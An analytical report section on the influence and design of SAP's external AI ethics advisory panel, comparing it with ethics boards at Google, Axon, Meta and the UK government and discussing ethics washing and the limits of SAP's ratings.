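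## How much influence does the external panel have, and how does it compare with others?

SAP's external panel gives advice and has no known power to approve, delay or stop a product. Its only traceable effects are a staff course and a series of internal talks. It may have achieved more, but SAP publishes very little about what the panel recommends.

### The 2023 meeting in Walldorf

The best-documented meeting took place over two days at SAP's headquarters in 2023. According to SAP (2023), the office of Daniel Schmid, the Chief Sustainability Officer, chaired it. The panel had a sponsor on the Executive Board, Thomas Saueressig, who then ran product engineering.

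On the first day, the panelists discussed use cases with built-in generative AI, which SAP's customers wanted as soon as possible. They asked whether these products protected people's identities, whether users had consented and understood the apps' limits, and who would be liable for mistakes. They also asked whether the pursuit of revenue and efficiency would increase risks to customers' data and SAP's reputation. The second day covered SAP's strategy for generative AI, human rights, and plans for training the workforce.

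SAP did not report how anyone answered these questions. It published only the panel's general conclusion that companies need to understand the dangers of generative AI to benefit fully from it, and that SAP's governance framework was "in a strong position" to manage them. The detailed findings went to the steering committee and the Executive Board, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel also had criticisms.

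SAP wrote that the panel "convenes twice a year" but also called the Walldorf gathering "this annual meeting". Both could be accurate if the panel holds one main meeting and one smaller one each year.

It is unclear who sponsors the panel now. On 17 November 2026, SAP (2026) announced that Saueressig, by then chief customer officer, would leave the company. SAP said he would start handing over his responsibilities in January 2027 but did not mention the panel.

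### What has the panel changed?

In an interview that SAP published with its report on the meeting, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, the South African philosopher on the panel, recalled that in 2022 the panel had discussed how SAP could talk to its staff about AI ethics, and how teams would feel if ethical concerns forced them to rethink or pause a project. She said SAP responded with an online course, "AI Ethics at SAP", and an internal speaker series. The result was modest but useful, because SAP's review process in 2022 relied on employees to notice problems.

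Ruttkamp-Bloem also said that "SAP listens to the panel" and that, unlike other companies she had advised, it would pause a project over ethical concerns and rethink it. Her experience elsewhere gives the comparison some weight. But she did not name a project that SAP had paused, and a company is unlikely to publish an interview that criticises it.

She said that the SAP team "doesn't actually need the panel!" She was praising the staff, who in her view had taught themselves about subjects such as structural bias. If she was right, the panel mostly confirmed what SAP's specialists already thought.

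SAP's adoption of UNESCO's principles in 2024 may be a larger effect of the panel. Ruttkamp-Bloem, who led the drafting of the UNESCO text, had praised its drafters in the interview a year earlier for taking care to use language that people in different societies would recognise.

No source shows that Ruttkamp-Bloem or the panel prompted the change. In the introduction to version 3.0 of its policy, SAP credits UNESCO and other outside frameworks but not the panel. SAP also had an obvious reason to choose a text with worldwide backing, because it sells software all over the world. Ruttkamp-Bloem may well have encouraged the choice, but the evidence is only circumstantial.

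### Does the panel review products?

SAP's 2022 policy set out the roles of the AI Ethics Office, the steering committee and the Sustainability Council, but not the panel's. It mentioned the panel only in the list of the committee's duties, one of which was to "align with and obtain insights from" the outside advisers. The panel had no part in settling disputed use cases.

SAP's training material gives the panel a bigger role. According to one lesson, the committee and the panel both review high-risk cases. According to another lesson in the same course, the committee approves these cases and the panel provides "independent feedback". *How organizations navigate AI ethics* (2023), by Tomoko Yokoi and Michael Wade of the Swiss business school IMD, also describes the panel as reviewing high-risk cases, as well as suggesting improvements to SAP's policy, but gives no source for either point.

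The panel discussed use cases in Walldorf, so these descriptions have some basis. But SAP regarded every generative AI use case as high-risk at the time, and advisers who met once or twice a year could hardly have reviewed them all. Most likely the panel discusses a few examples while the committee handles individual cases.

*SCOR* (2025), a paper that proposes a framework for AI governance, could lead readers to overestimate the panel's power. It cites the IMD article and mentions SAP's two bodies as a real example, then describes an imaginary company whose oversight board can veto products. Nothing suggests that SAP's panel has a veto.

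### How well is the panel designed?

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. The paper is mainly for developers of the most advanced AI, but most of its questions also apply to SAP.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI ethics board could advise the board of directors, oversee releases, interpret the company's principles and protect whistleblowers, among other responsibilities. SAP's panel mainly advises, and its findings go to the Executive Board, which runs the company and can keep the panel's criticism to itself. By "board of directors", Schuett and colleagues mean a body that oversees the managers and can replace them. At SAP that is the Supervisory Board, which SAP did not list among the recipients of the panel's findings.

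The panel seems to be a group of individuals whom SAP invites rather than a separate legal entity, and SAP staff chair its main meeting. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed Facebook and Instagram posts, is much more separate from the company. Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds the company that hires the board's members as contractors. This makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling.

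SAP named five panelists in 2018 and five in 2023, while most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at had between 10 and 20 members. A small group can talk more easily, but one member's conflict of interest, such as that of Kagermann, SAP's former chief executive, matters more. The panel's strength is the seniority of its members. Schuett and colleagues consider seniority especially important for boards that can only advise, because managers are more likely to take senior people seriously.

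Nothing suggests that SAP has to follow the panel's advice. This is normal. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's. Even internal oversight is often weak at the companies that build the most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found risk oversight by the board of directors at only three of 12 developers. One was OpenAI, whose directors can reverse management's decisions.

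The Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, another AI developer, is a closer comparison for SAP's panel. Anthropic consults the trust on changes to its safety policy and gives it a report on a model's safeguards before deploying the model. SAP has not publicly promised its panel anything so specific.

Advisers without binding powers can still put pressure on a company by publishing their views or resigning. A resignation works best when the public knows who the advisers are. SAP's responsible AI page named none of the panelists in 2026, so outsiders would not notice if one resigned in protest without saying so publicly.

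SAP mentions no budget or staff for the panel, while Meta's board had $20 million a year. Access to information probably matters more. An outside board depends largely on what the company shares, and Schuett and colleagues warn that this information can be late, incomplete or flattering to the company. They recommend that members find their own contacts among employees and check important claims against several sources. For example, to judge the applicant-ranking tool described earlier, SAP's panelists would need to see the bias test results as well as a demonstration.

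### Google, Axon and the UK government

Google's panel lasted nine days. Walker (2019) announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, with eight members, including the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Google planned to publish a report on the council's discussions. But two of the appointments caused an outcry, with internal petitions to remove those members, and Acquisti resigned. Google ended the council on 4 April, saying it "can't function as we wanted".

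SAP avoided this problem by choosing people few would object to. It may also have faced less scrutiny because most people affected by its software have never heard of the company.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, did much more before it collapsed. The Policing Project, an outside organisation, did research and drafted reports for the board, which published two annual reports. In June 2022 nine of its eleven members publicly resigned after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Schuett and colleagues say Axon had not consulted the board about those plans, while IMD attributes the resignations to Axon ignoring the board's advice.

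Later that year Axon announced a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products. The case shows that even an active, well-supported board can do little if the company does not consult it before making a decision. SAP has not said publicly which decisions, if any, it must bring to its panel.

The UK government has a newer panel, which advises on the responsible use of AI in public services. Under its terms of reference, in Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025), the panel's advice is not binding. But the terms specify the number of members, the quorum of six, the time commitment of one or two hours a month and the duty to publish a short summary of each full meeting. An outside member chairs the panel, which develops its own work programme in discussion with the responsible minister. It can examine government AI projects in detail, except those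 with a high security classification.

The Government Digital Service's (GDS) Responsible AI Advisory Panel first met in March 2026, about eight months after the government published the panel's terms. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), its chair, Jeni Tennison, reported that the panel had begun to advise teams working on AI tutoring and on Gov Voice, an AI system for public services. She also wrote that it is "not a governance body" and cannot assure the public that the government uses AI responsibly. SAP is less cautious and counts its own panel among its "governance bodies". Schmid said in 2023 that his office, which is part of SAP, ran the process "to guarantee independent oversight".

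| | Google | Axon | UK government | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside members | 8 | 11 | 8 to 12 | 5 named in 2018, 5 in 2023 |
| Meetings | 4 planned for 2019 | 2 a year, plus informal contact | At least 4 a year | 1 or 2 a year |
| Pay | None | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting | None | Not disclosed |
| Public reporting | One report planned | Two annual reports | Meeting summaries, with a final report planned | SAP's own accounts |
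| Outcome | Ended after nine days | Most members resigned in 2022 | One-year pilot, began in 2026 | Still listed in 2026 |

All four panels could only advise. SAP's has lasted the longest, but outsiders can learn the least about it. Publishing a list of members and a page of rules would not reveal trade secrets, though the need to protect such secrets is perhaps a reason for a company to disclose less than a government.

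### Does the panel mainly serve SAP's reputation?

Critics of corporate ethics panels often accuse companies of "ethics washing", or advertising a commitment to ethics without acting on it. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) propose that an ethics body has real power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, would be difficult to replace, and is so central that the company's work would suffer without it. They call a body without such power "merely symbolic" and give Google's council as an example.

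SAP's panel would probably fail this test. If it stopped meeting, the steering committee and the AI Ethics Office could keep reviewing products as before. And if Ruttkamp-Bloem was right that SAP's team does not need the panel, the panel is not hard to replace either.

But the test seems too strict for a group of advisers. The panel had no power to demand the staff course, which came out of one of its discussions, and a good question from an outsider can lead an engineer to change a design. Biddle and colleagues acknowledge that a weak ethics body may do some good, and that having one does not prove a company is ethics washing.

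Competition could also weaken the panel without anyone at SAP intending it. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses public documents and reports to study Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong argues that ethics bodies can continue to exist formally while losing influence, because faster releases leave less time for review and advisers cannot take a concern further. The study does not cover SAP, but SAP's customers were pressing for generative AI in 2023, and the company could release many products between panel meetings.

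The main argument in the panel's defence is that advice can work in private. BSR's *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards* describes such boards as a space for debate and informed decisions. A company can show unreleased products to advisers it trusts, and they can criticise an idea without attracting press coverage. SAP's recent behaviour fits this explanation quite well, since a company that wanted the panel mainly for publicity would presumably name its members on its website. In any case, as another IMD article points out, ethics boards have not given companies the immunity from criticism they had hoped for.

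There is not yet enough research to determine how much influence SAP's external panel has or how it compares with others. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. The outsiders it mentions are people such as end users, subject experts and workers who label data, so it provides little evidence about standing panels of professors.

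The argument for privacy is convincing for the panel's discussions, but it is not a reason for SAP to withhold the members' names, terms of office or the number of meetings. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises an ethics body must answer questions about it in good faith. That seems fair to ask of SAP, which has mentioned its panel in public since 2018.

### What do SAP's ratings measure?

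SAP also claims in its training material that in 2024 it was one of only six companies to meet all the criteria of the ethical AI indicator from the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies. SAP does not list the criteria, so readers cannot tell from its claim alone whether the alliance assessed policies or conduct.

Speaking about her experience with the alliance in her 2023 interview, Ruttkamp-Bloem said that SAP was among the 22 percent of companies that "say anything about ethics" on their websites. That figure measures what companies publish, and the later rating may well measure the same thing.

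The second rating, the 12.4 percent figure mentioned earlier, also measures policies, not conduct. Lombana Diaz and Welsch cite it alongside reports from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, working with UNESCO, and from a coalition of organisations concerned with ethical AI, but do not say which report it comes from.

Such evidence has limits. Medert (2026), a member of SAP's steering committee, wrote in *Your AI Advantage Will Come From Governance, Not Performance* that a policy "does not establish effective oversight on its own".
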